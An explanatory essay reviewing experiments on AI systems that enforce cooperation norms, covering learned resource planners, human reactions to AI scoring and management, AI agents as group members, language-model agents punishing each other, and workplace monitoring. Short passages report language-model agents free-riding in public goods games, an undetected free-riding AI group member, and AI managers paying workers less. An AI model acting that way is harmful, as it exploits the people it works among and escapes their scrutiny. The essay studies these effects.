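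McKee's team also found that a simple rule could replace its planner. The planners therefore look most useful for discovering rules that people can then read, test and argue about. An organization may be able to get the benefits without leaving a neural network in charge.

### Larger simulated networks

Groups of four or 16 are small compared with most workplaces and online communities. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) trained a planner on simulated networks of 50 members. Each member belongs to several overlapping pools, one centered on themselves and one on each neighbor. Members need a minimum stock of resources to contribute, and this minimum is higher for those with more neighbors.

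The two basic rules failed much as they had before. Equal allocation drove cooperation to nearly zero. Proportional allocation left about half of the members cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, because members who ran out of resources could never contribute again. In networks where a few members have most of the links, the learned planner brought cooperation close to 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

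When the planner trained without guidance, it failed in all eight attempts, and cooperation averaged 5%. It succeeded in seven of eight attempts when it first imitated a set of simple rules, including a version of the rule from the common-pool experiment.

The planner was also fragile. Oin and colleagues trained it on runs of 200 steps, then tested it on new networks for 20,000 steps. In two of the four types of network, cooperation rose and then declined, while inequality increased. A simpler rule they derived from the planner was more robust. It leaves more resources with poorly connected members, allocates resources to moderately connected members mostly according to their contributions, and shares resources more equally around the best-connected members.

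So the simple substitute was again at least as good as the original, and this time it was more reliable. But the group members were simulated and tended to copy neighbors who were earning more, while real people also have other reasons to contribute or stop. The results are therefore better evidence of how planners fail in unfamiliar networks than of how a community of 50 people would behave.

### When people adapt to the planner

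All of these planners trained on simulated players with fixed strategies. Such players can respond to what happens in a game, but they don't learn the planner's weaknesses over many games. People under a permanent system would have time and reason to do so. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a simulated economy in which the agents kept learning, and some learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years.

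The simple pool rule has a weakness of this kind. Suppose three members always return 80% of what they receive and the fourth never returns anything. The rule shuts the fourth member out at first, but once the others refill the pool, it shares the pool almost equally again. After a few rounds, the free-rider keeps about 20 units a round on average, while each of the others keeps about 11. If the free-rider returned 80% too, they would keep only 10.

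The exploitation works only while the others stay generous. If they return 71%, the pool stays at 150 after the first betrayal and the free-rider never gets back in. Real contributors would probably give less once they noticed the exploitation, which would stop it but also leave the pool smaller. A planner with a memory could in principle recognize repeat offenders, but only if its training had included some.

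The only test of adaptation so far is short but encouraging. In their last experiment, Koster and colleagues had the same groups play three games in a row under either the retrained planner or the proportional rule. The amount members kept grew from the first game to the third under the planner. It fell under the proportional rule, even though those players were told how much they could sustainably keep. People who got to know the planner cooperated more, at least over about 80 rounds and for small sums.

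## How do people respond to being scored or punished by a machine?

The planners in those experiments controlled coins, links and a common pool, but they didn't grade anyone's conduct. Many AI enforcers do, and people may react differently to a bad grade or a fine when it comes from a machine. If they resent it less, enforcement could become calmer and cheaper, but also easier to abuse.

### Scores from peers and scores from a model

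Bai, Wei and Xue (2023), in *Endogenous AI-tocracy*, registered an experiment at Wuhan University that directly compares scores from group members with scores from a machine in the same game. Groups of four play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Two members receive 40 tokens a round and the other two receive 20. The first version of the registration, *Digital punishment* (2023), gives the marginal per capita return as 1.6, but this is probably the multiplier on the pot. Split among four members, that would make the return 0.4, which is common in these games. With a true return of 1.6, members would gain from every token they contributed, so there would be no dilemma.

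The first experiment has five conditions and a planned 368 participants. In one condition, nobody scores anyone. In the other four, everyone gets a public score after each round, either from the other members or from a machine-learning model trained on members' earlier ratings of each other. The score either has no direct consequence or leads to a deduction that grows the further the score is below the maximum.

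In the second experiment, 160 participants vote on whether their group should adopt the AI score, again with or without deductions. The software picks one member's vote at random and applies it to the whole group, so nobody can gain by voting against their real preference. Members vote again halfway through, which should show whether experience changes their minds.

The registry lists the trial as completed in 2023 but links to no results, and no results paper seems to have appeared. The only published finding is in a later registration from the same team, *AI Empowerment or AI Replacement* (Bai, 2023), which states in one sentence that AI scores increased cooperation and that people became more willing to accept them as they gained experience or saw cooperation get worse. The sentence gives no figures and doesn't compare the model with human raters. The team originally predicted that AI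 scores would make deductions more effective but weaken the community's own enforcement. That is plausible, because a low rating from three people also expresses their disapproval, but the published sentence doesn't show whether it happened.

A model trained on peers' ratings can also inherit their biases. Suppose members rate each other one point for every four tokens contributed, up to ten points, and each missing point costs the rated member one token. A rich member who gives all 40 tokens scores 10. A poor member who gives all 20 scores 5, the same as a rich member who gives half, and cannot avoid losing five tokens every round. A model trained on those ratings would penalize poor members in the same way. With enough data, the model would probably average out one member's grudge against another, which is an advantage over peer scoring, but it would keep any prejudice that most raters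 share. In a city where students punish generous members as harshly as free-riders, it could learn to give generous members low scores.

According to *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (2026), members of legally protected groups react more negatively to algorithmic discrimination when it comes from unrepresentative training data or from rules that use a stand-in for the protected trait.

### Choosing who punishes

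In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) let rule-breakers choose their punisher. Four members of each group received 200 points a round, with m = 0.5, and were supposed to contribute all of them. Anyone who contributed less had to be punished, and chose either a computer or the fifth member, who never contributed, as the punisher. Groups changed after each of the 20 rounds, so nobody could develop a feud with a particular punisher.

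In the first treatment, rule-breakers knew the penalty in advance, and the human and the computer had to apply the same penalty table. Someone who contributed 100 points might lose 95. The second treatment had a mild table, which took 95 points from that person, and a severe one, which took 150. The computer picked between the tables at random with equal chances, while the human could choose. In the third treatment, rule-breakers knew only that they would lose some points.

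Rule-breakers who had held back a lot preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. They may have chosen it mainly for the better odds, rather than out of trust in machines. In the second treatment, the computer offered an even chance of the mild penalty, and someone who had kept most of their points could reasonably expect an annoyed human to choose the severe one more than half the time.

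On average, participants rated the two punishers as about equally fair. The exception was in the second treatment, where they rated a mild penalty as fairer when a human chose it than when it came from the computer (p = 0.0002). The other two treatments showed no such difference. People apparently give credit for mercy when they know that a human punisher could have been harsher, but not when a computer picks the mild penalty at random.

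The people choosing a punisher were also unusual because large violations always lost them money. Keeping 100 points gained a member 50 but cost at least 95. Participants who liked taking risks broke the rule more often, and their preferences about punishers may differ from those of free-riders who have a real incentive to cheat.

*Ruled by robots* (2024), an experiment on redistributing money, found a similar gap between choosing a machine and liking its decisions. More than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, yet participants rated the humans' decisions more favorably. A vote to adopt an AI enforcer is therefore weak evidence that members will be content with its decisions. The second vote in the Wuhan design is more informative, because by then members have had ten rounds to find out whether they are content.

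### Lower pay without complaint

The strongest evidence that people react less to a machine comes from a simulated workplace in the video game Minecraft. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 382 players as workers. Each had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe while a manager watched. After each attempt, the manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively.

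Some workers had a human manager, some had a human manager advised by an AI system, and the rest had one of two AI managers. One AI manager applied rules about how quickly a worker moved through the steps toward a pickaxe. The other was a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a chain of simple tests, trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos.

| | Human | Human with AI advice | Rule-based AI | Decision-tree AI |
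|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated advanced | 46% | 31% | 1% | 1% |
| Rated beginner | 23% | 17% | 11% | 47% |
| Average pay per attempt | 29¢ | 26¢ | 18¢ | 11¢ |
| Fairness, compared with human | – | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower |
| Motivation, compared with human | – | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers, but its workers found their treatment just as fair on average and reported no clear loss of motivation. Under human managers, workers thought a rating was much fairer when it matched or beat their own estimate of their skill. This effect was less than half as large under the rule-based AI. Since workers who felt fairly treated in one round tended to be more motivated in the next, a weaker reaction to disappointing ratings would protect motivation. Dong and colleagues attribute the pattern to a weaker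 emotional response, which they inferred from the fairness ratings rather than measured directly.

"Tolerate lower pay" overstates what happened. The 40% figure compares different groups of workers, so no worker saw their pay fall by that much, and none knew what the others earned. The rule-based AI also gave the lowest rating half as often as human managers did. Its workers earned less mainly because it almost never gave the highest rating, and missing out on the highest rating is easier to overlook than getting the lowest. The difference came to about 33 cents over three attempts, and workers also received a $7.80 participation fee. People might react differently to losing 40% of their wages.

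The experiment also doesn't clearly show that the rule-based AI and the decision tree affected motivation differently. The rule-based AI's estimated effect was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05. The decision tree's effect was −0.14, which the researchers count as a real drop, but it falls within that interval.

Workers whose human managers received AI advice reacted to disappointing ratings much as workers under other human managers did, which suggests that whether the manager is a machine matters. But the advised managers also gave far more top ratings than the AI that advised them. A cleaner test would give workers identical ratings and vary only whether they were labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

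The decision tree's results show that workers' tolerance has limits. The tree paid 60% less than human managers did and rated nearly half of all attempts as beginner's work, although only 8% of workers had described themselves as beginners. Workers noticed this, so an operator who wanted to pay less without trouble would do better to withhold praise than to give low ratings.

Both AI managers were designed using human judgments, yet both were harsher than the human managers. A second worry about the Wuhan design is therefore that training a model on people's ratings can pass on their biases without their generosity.

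### The case for less resentment

When an enforcer keeps accurate records and members support the norm it enforces, a calmer reaction is useful because it makes feuds like those in Melbourne less likely.

Dismissal is a more serious penalty than a missed bonus of a few cents. In Corgnet's *An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals*, either a human boss or an algorithm decided which of two workers to dismiss. Across a broad range of tasks, dismissed workers reacted more negatively to the boss's decision than to the algorithm's, and spitefulness made the reaction stronger. However, the algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, while the boss could use any criterion. Workers may have resented the boss's discretion more than being judged by a human. If so, a human who followed a published rule could avoid much of this resentment.

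A calmer reaction to machines is of little use unless people also follow their rules, which they seem to do about as often as they follow a person's. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 977 Americans started with 20 coins worth 10 cents each and lost one per second. They could stop the loss at any time and keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait until a sign changed, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. When told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% when another participant had chosen it.

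Compliance also depended on what participants thought others would do and approve of, in much the same way for both sources of the rule. An AI enforcer may therefore draw on ordinary social expectations even when it can't fine anyone. Most participants obeyed a pointless and costly rule from a chatbot, so high compliance is no evidence that a machine's norm is worth following.

People may also accept a machine's verdict on difficult cases. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes an experiment on justified defection, the refusal to help someone who has refused others. Participants were somewhat less willing to accept a negative judgment of such a refusal, but whether the judgment came from an AI or a human manager made no significant difference.

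### The case against silence

Anger at unfair treatment also discourages people from treating others unfairly. A manager who underpays half the team can expect arguments, resignations and perhaps a union. Dong and colleagues warn that AI management could weaken this deterrent and lead to "silent exploitation". Their experiment can't show whether this would happen, because it lasted only about 40 minutes and the workers couldn't talk to each other or to their managers. Outside the laboratory, workers have sometimes gamed such systems or organized against them.

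Being treated unfairly by an AI can make people less willing to punish unfairness by other people. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 people, who first received an unfair share from either an AI or a human. They could then punish a different person who had acted unfairly, at a cost to themselves. In the last experiment, with 1,004 participants, 64% punished after unfair treatment by an AI and 77% after unfair treatment by a human. Participants blamed the AI less, and this seems to have reduced their desire to see any injustice punished. If a group hands part of its enforcement to an unfair machine, its members might therefore become less willing to do the rest.

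People who delegate decisions to a machine may escape blame for them. *Hiding behind machines*, by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily when they delegated a harmful task to a machine rather than to another person. This gives employers a reason to automate unpopular decisions even if the machine is no more accurate than a person.

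People may feel less gratitude, as well as less anger, when a machine makes the decision. In a lending game reported in *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the lending decision, and the drop was larger for delegation to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers explained that the lender had put in little effort. Corgnet's study gives weak evidence of the same effect. Workers who kept their jobs generally performed better when a human had chosen them than when an algorithm had, though the difference wasn't significant for most tasks. Cooperation often depends on people doing more than anyone checks, so a group may not be better off with an enforcer that removes both resentment and goodwill.

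A survey about fairness might miss a drop in performance under automation. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) compared managers who awarded a bonus after seeing a worker's performance with managers who had to set the threshold in advance for an automated process. Workers chose significantly lower performance under automation, even though they rated both processes as about equally fair and trustworthy. Strobel considers the more likely cause to be that workers expected different thresholds under the two processes. Workers picked their performance level from a list instead of doing real work, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a workplace.

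### Why people also object to machines

However, people do not always see machines as fair. CUHK Business School describes three experiments by Choi Sungwoo and colleagues, in which nearly 700 people imagined that either an AI or a human was deciding on their promotion or performance review. Participants reacted more negatively to the AI, partly because they felt it reduced employees to numbers. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than the same proceedings before a human.

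The results probably differ partly because of the method. These participants judged an imagined decision, while those in Minecraft had just received a real one, and people may dislike the idea of an AI manager more than the experience of having one. But people can also dislike a procedure and still take its results less personally. If they think a machine can't understand them, they have little reason to feel insulted when it gives them a low score.

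People tend to excuse unfair decisions that benefit them, but *When AI is fairer than humans* reports three experiments in which this bias was weaker when the decision-maker was an AI. People who benefit from a biased AI enforcer may therefore be less inclined to defend it than they would be to defend a biased boss. This could make reform easier, if someone raises the issue.

There is fairly good evidence that people react less strongly to unfair decisions from a machine than from a person when the stakes are small and the encounter is short. Whether this helps a group depends on how often the enforcer is right, which is harder to find out when people protest less. Suppose a rule wrongly penalizes 60 members a month, and the operator reviews any rule that draws ten complaints in a month. If a third of those members would complain about a human manager, the 20 complaints lead to a review.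 If only a tenth complain about a machine, the six complaints are too few for a review and the rule stays in place. These rates are invented, but if complaints fall after automation, the operator can't tell from the number alone whether errors have become rarer or members have stopped objecting.

SDA Bocconi Insight, a business school's account of the indifference experiments, recommends letting people appeal. Chen and colleagues found that a hearing and easier-to-understand decisions narrowed the fairness gap between AI and human judges. But people usually appeal only when they feel wronged enough to do so. If members don't mind a machine's mistakes, they may not appeal and the mistakes may continue, so an operator would also have to check penalties that nobody has contested.

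## What changes when some group members are AI systems?

The AI systems described so far judged or managed groups of people. An AI system can also be a member of a group, such as a software agent that does part of a team's work. It can contribute or free-ride like any other member, and the other members have to decide whether to treat it as they treat each other.

### One machine among people

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had groups of three people and one computer player play ten rounds of the public goods game, with 100 tokens each per round and m = 0.375. They told some groups that the computer player was a human and others that it was an AI. It either always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution from the previous round.

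The AI label made almost no difference to how much the 236 participants in the final sample contributed. Contributions were 0.4 tokens lower with the label, and the researchers could rule out an average difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. How much people gave depended mostly on what they and the rest of the group had given in the previous round.

However, participants saw only the group's total, and nobody could punish anyone. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups where members can't tell who gave what. People contributed about as much alongside a computer player that gave nothing as alongside one that gave everything. Most participants in the AI condition thought the AI had helped the group succeed, although about a third of them had played with one that never contributed. A free-riding AI system could probably go unnoticed for a long time in a group that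 tracks only its total output.

### Suspecting that others use AI

People may react more strongly when the other humans in the group might be taking advice from AI. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, had groups of four play a single round with 20 tokens each and m = 0.4. Participants contributed 9.53 tokens on average when nobody could use AI. When they couldn't use it but knew that some of the others could, they contributed 7.39, or 22% less. (The paper reports a 29% drop because it divides by the lower number.)

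The share of conditional cooperators stayed about the same, so people were still willing to match what others gave. But they felt more distant from members who might be using AI, and they thought the others would consider a lower contribution appropriate. The mere possibility of AI advice therefore seems to have weakened the cooperation norm. Part of the drop may have happened simply because the rules denied these participants a tool that others could use.

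The same people also put in less effort in a second game, where everyone's earnings from a shared project depended on the member who worked least. They committed 10.4 hours out of 20 instead of 12.6. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected more effort, because they thought AI advice would make it clearer that everyone gains if all work hard.

The two experiments are compatible, partly because their participants had different information. In the single-round experiment, people could only guess what the others would do, while Mutzner's participants saw the group's total after every round. Information can't be the whole explanation, because contributions in Mutzner's groups were already similar at the start. The type of AI involvement probably matters too. A single computer player doesn't change how the other two people think, whereas AI advice could make any of the others more calculating. A direct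 test would compare an AI member with AI-advised humans in the same game.

### When all the partners seem to be machines

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (2025), Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues studied nearly 2,000 people who played 20 rounds in groups of four. All the players were human, but the researchers told some participants that their three partners were machines. Any difference in cooperation therefore came from what people believed about their partners, not from how machines play.

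| What members could see and do | How much more people gave when they thought their partners were human (95% confidence interval, in tokens) |
|---|---|
| See the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each member's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions, reward and punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but only using both together removed the clear gap between supposed machines and people. Even then, there could still be a gap of about 2 tokens.

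The threat of punishment worked about as well with partners believed to be machines as with people, although members used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish. Rewards worked less well. People who thought their partners were machines tended to give less after two or three partners had rewarded them, perhaps to test how little they could give and still earn rewards. They stopped doing this when their partners could also punish. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

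When people knew that their partners were human, having both tools raised contributions no more than having one. When the researchers told people that only one or two of the other players were machines, they cooperated as much as people in all-human groups, which agrees with Mutzner's result. Adding one AI system to a team is therefore a poor reason for stricter enforcement, though replacing most of the team might be a better one.

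### Punishing people who use AI

AI can also give people a new norm to enforce against each other. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) first asked people to count emojis in five picture grids for a bonus of up to £1. Some could click a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct. Another 491 people in the UK then received 40 pence each, which they could keep or spend on destroying the first group's bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed 5 pence, and the spender gained nothing.

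On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had used the model for all five grids. Doing so cost them about 7 pence, nearly a fifth of what they had. Some people destroy money in such games for no obvious reason, so the 36% isn't purely a reaction to AI use. But participants destroyed more of a person's bonus the more often that person had used the model, which is hard to explain by general spite.

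The rules allowed people to use the button, and using it took no money from anyone. The punishers were apparently enforcing a norm that people should earn rewards through their own effort, though the people they punished had never agreed to it. They also distrusted denials, and destroyed more of a person's money when that person merely reported never using the model than when the record confirmed it. So an honest non-user can lose money because others don't believe them, and good conduct can't prevent this false positive. An AI enforcer trained on judgments like these could learn to penalize AI use even where the rules allow it.

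### Sanctions among AI agents

Researchers have also run public goods games in which every player is a language model that receives the rules and past results as text and replies with a decision. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Agents had 20 tokens to contribute, and those in the sanctioning group had another 20 for sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token, while each token spent on punishment took away three.

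| | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (late rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

All the models rewarded more often than they punished, while people did the opposite. The paper also argues that models trained to reason before answering are more likely to free-ride. o1-mini fits that pattern, but o3-mini, which also reasons, never free-rode at its medium setting. With at most five runs per model, the results are weak evidence about reasoning in general.

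The Llama agents contributed 5 tokens more than the GPT-4o agents but earned slightly less, 46.8 tokens a round compared with 48.1. Without rewards or punishments, they would have earned about 51 (40 + 0.6 × 18.7). Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, while each punishment destroys four, so the Llama agents' punishments, though rare, probably account for most of the 4-token shortfall from 51.

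Two other experiments left out the choice of group and added the usual 1:3 punishment stage. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, in the game from the 16-city experiment. Punishment didn't raise final-round contributions at any size, and average contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with it. At three sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment, as generous students did in some cities. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round, so revenge doesn't explain this pattern. The largest version mostly punished low contributors instead. Teo treats these patterns as tentative because they also changed with the wording of the instructions.

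Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Punishment significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Several models already contributed nearly everything without punishment, so punishment could hardly raise their contributions. The models were also sensitive to trivial details. In a different game, reversing the order of the two options lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

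Whether a model punishes can depend on the set-up. GPT-4o almost never punished anyone in the game with two groups. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), agents running on the same model watched someone refuse to share $10. They could pay $2 to take $6 from that person but could not reward anyone. The agents punished every time until the researchers gave them individual personalities. An operator might therefore turn a lenient enforcer into a harsh one by changing its options or a few lines of its instructions, and would have to test it again after each change.

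All of these models are older or much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how those systems would use sanctions.

### Silly rules

Agents can also learn to enforce norms by trial and error, and pointless norms can help them learn. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, and silly if it doesn't. A speed limit is important, while a dress code is usually silly. Silly rules can still matter a lot to the people who follow them. Among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, men smoke the feathers of their arrows and keep the arrows warm, although neither practice seems to make the arrows work better. The others mock the one man who makes his arrows differently.

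Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that people can learn from silly rules whether their group still enforces its norms. In their simulations, groups start with 100 members, who repeatedly meet in pairs. At each meeting, one member of the pair is a bystander, and an outsider obeys a rule only if that bystander is willing to punish violations. If the rule is important, the other member gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 point when the outsider doesn't. Members don't know how many of the others are willing to punish, and they leave for good once staying no longer seems worthwhile. With a silly rule, they can learn whether one more bystander would punish without risking a point.

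Suppose 70% of members are punishers, so the group is worth staying in. Someone who has seen only three bystanders has a 22% chance of having met mostly non-punishers, in which case they might leave by mistake. If silly rules let them see another 12 bystanders in the same period, that chance falls to 5%.

In the simulations, groups with many silly rules survived false alarms better. They also broke up faster when there really were too few punishers, which saved members from staying in a failing group. But the rules had to take very few points from members. When showing a willingness to punish took away 0.02 points per interaction, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly.

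Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a second benefit, which is practice at enforcement. Their agents gathered berries of 24 colors, worth 4 points each. One color was poisonous and, after a delay of 100 steps, cut the value of every later berry to 1 point. Agents could also punish another agent by giving up 20 points to deduct 35 from the other's score. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry put a visible mark on the eater, and anyone who punished a marked agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15. In others, eating one particular harmless berry led to the same mark.

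Agents without any taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Those with both taboos avoided it better than those with only the useful one. They had more early opportunities to practice punishing and to learn that eating certain berries led to punishment. They also kept punishing accurately, whereas some populations with only the useful taboo went back to punishing unmarked agents. However, the extra taboo raised the group's total earnings only in the middle of training. The later paper *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) also concludes that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms in general.

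This is a weak argument for trivial rules in a workplace with an automatic enforcer. The simulated agents had to learn how to punish and whether others would punish. Software that applies a rule every time doesn't need to practice punishing, and employees will soon know that it punishes.

The experiment also distinguishes how well agents enforce a norm from whether the norm is useful. The researchers chose both taboos and rewarded agents equally for enforcing either one. To an agent deciding whom to punish, breaking the pointless taboo looked the same as breaking the useful one. Even if violations fall and agents punish accurately, we therefore can't tell from those results which taboo protects anyone.

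*Reading the Room* (2026) deliberately uses this separation to test whether language models can learn what a community enforces. Its 48 norms are invented and arbitrary, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", so a model can't rely on what it already knows about good behavior. For the same reason, a high score would be no evidence that the model can tell a useful norm from a useless or harmful one.

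To find out whether a norm is worth enforcing, someone has to see what happens without it. In the berry game, they would let agents eat each forbidden berry unpunished and check which agents later earn less.

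## What does monitoring do to people at work?

Most real-world comparisons between people with and without an enforcer come from workplaces. Electronic monitoring is the automatic collection of data on workers' activity, output, location or speech. It has been controversial since the 1980s, and researchers have studied it in offices, factories and call centers. Few of these studies involve AI, but an AI system has to monitor workers before it can score them, so the older findings are a reasonable guide to the effects of monitoring itself.

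### Small effects on average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, many of which were probably also in the first paper. Both papers report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

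| Relationship between monitoring and... | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Rule-breaking and other counterproductive behavior | – | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If half of the workers are monitored, a correlation of 0.19 means that a randomly chosen monitored worker is more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 61% of the time. For a correlation of 0.11, the figure is about 56%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

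There is little sign that monitored people do better work, which makes the extra stress harder to justify. Ravid and colleagues found a small gain (0.11) when they looked only at people's core tasks. The team's expanded 2023 analysis found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. In *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) also judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral, but König co-wrote the 2022 analysis, so this opinion isn't entirely independent.

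Monitoring's effect on stress is also more predictable than its effect on performance. Ravid and colleagues estimate that the true effect on stress mostly lies between 0.15 and 0.23, while the true effect on performance mostly lies between −0.18 and 0.28. An employer can therefore expect monitoring to add some stress in almost any workplace, but performance may go up or down.

The effects may be larger in real jobs than these averages suggest. Siegel and colleagues found that laboratory studies probably understate monitoring's effects on satisfaction, stress and performance. In one such study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, whereas workers can spend years under a scoring system.

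### Feeling less responsible

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies in which monitored employees broke rules more, even though monitoring should deter rule-breaking by making people more likely to get caught. In a survey of more than 100 US employees, those who were monitored were more likely to do things like steal equipment or deliberately work slowly. This could simply mean that employers watch people more closely where misconduct is already common. But in the second study, the researchers gave about 200 other employees tasks on which they could cheat, and the half who were told they were being monitored cheated more.

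Thiel and colleagues think that people who know they are being watched feel less responsible for their own conduct, usually without noticing, and then do things they would otherwise consider wrong. Workers who felt their employer treated them fairly were less likely to lose this sense of responsibility.

Thiel told BRINK News that the correlation between monitoring and misconduct was strong, but the average correlation across many studies is 0.09, which is weak. The benefit of a system that reliably catches a particular kind of misconduct could easily outweigh this effect. The loss of responsibility probably matters most for conduct that nobody records. A cashier who says "thank you" because the headset is recording may take less care with the order.

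People may also hold back because control signals distrust. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), a laboratory game in which a "worker" with 120 points decides how many to give up, and an "employer" receives twice that amount. The employer can first require the worker to give up a set minimum. When that minimum was 10 points, workers gave up an average of 23 points if the employer left them free and 17.5 if the employer imposed it. The most selfish workers gave up more under the minimum, but the others reduced what they gave by a larger amount in total.

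*Hidden Costs of Control* has since become a label for this effect, and *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* found it even when both sides stood to gain financially from the same choice. The losses were smaller when the restriction was a rule set in advance for everybody than when one person imposed it on another. This favors software that treats all workers alike over a supervisor who singles people out. But people in the employer's role were less willing to impose restrictions as general rules.

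### Behind the curtain

The best-known field experiment on privacy at work took place in a factory in southern China that was then the world's second largest producer of mobile phones. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, first placed three students on the production lines as ordinary workers for a month. Managers could see across the whole factory floor, but the students found that workers were hiding a lot from management, including methods that sped up the work.

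Bernstein had planned to make the lines even more visible. Then a worker said that a curtain around the whole line would make everyone more productive, and Bernstein tested that instead. The factory put curtains around two randomly chosen lines for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so four of the 32 groups of workers had a curtain.

| Defect-free units per hour | Before the curtain | After |
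|---|---|---|
| Lines with a curtain | 216 | 240 |
| Other lines | 219 | 218 |

Output behind the curtain rose by about 11%. The gain was 7% to 8% in Bernstein's more detailed models, which allow for lasting differences between the lines. It is unlikely that people worked harder because they knew they were being studied, since the night shift believed the curtain was there for something the day shift was doing, and its output rose even more.

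Workers said the improvement came from being able to adjust the line when a small problem came up, try out ideas before having to explain them to management, and avoid interruptions. Before the curtain was installed, anyone who departed from official procedure to fix a problem risked being blamed for it. One of Bernstein's undercover students saw a line wait two hours for the engineer who could authorize a repair. Behind the curtain, workers learned the jobs next to theirs and moved to wherever work was piling up.

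With the curtain up, engineers and managers could still see each line's output on their computers, and workers on the same line could see more of what their colleagues were doing, because nobody had to hide it. The experiment suggests that managers can learn too much about how people work, even when they have good reason to measure the results. It doesn't show that people work better when nobody measures anything. Only two lines were behind curtains, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

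A camera system that compared each worker's movements with the official procedure would have flagged many of the adjustments that raised output. More accurate cameras wouldn't prevent these false positives, because the system would have seen the movements correctly and the fault would have been in the procedure.

### When monitoring pays

Monitoring has worked well in some businesses. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 US restaurants that introduced software to alert managers to signs of theft by staff. Revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the reduction in theft could explain, probably because servers who could no longer steal put more effort into selling. The restaurants didn't adopt the software at random, so its effect is harder to isolate than the curtain's, but the study covers many more workplaces.

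Theft is a good target for monitoring because nearly everyone agrees it is wrong and the till records it fairly directly. US servers also earn much of their income from tips, so those who sell more usually earn more, whereas a worker who follows an imposed script more closely may get nothing for it.

In call centers too, field studies reported in *The Invisible Eye?* found that employees whose performance was assessed more often handled their calls better. The frequency of the assessments wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about those employees or their supervisors may explain part of the difference.

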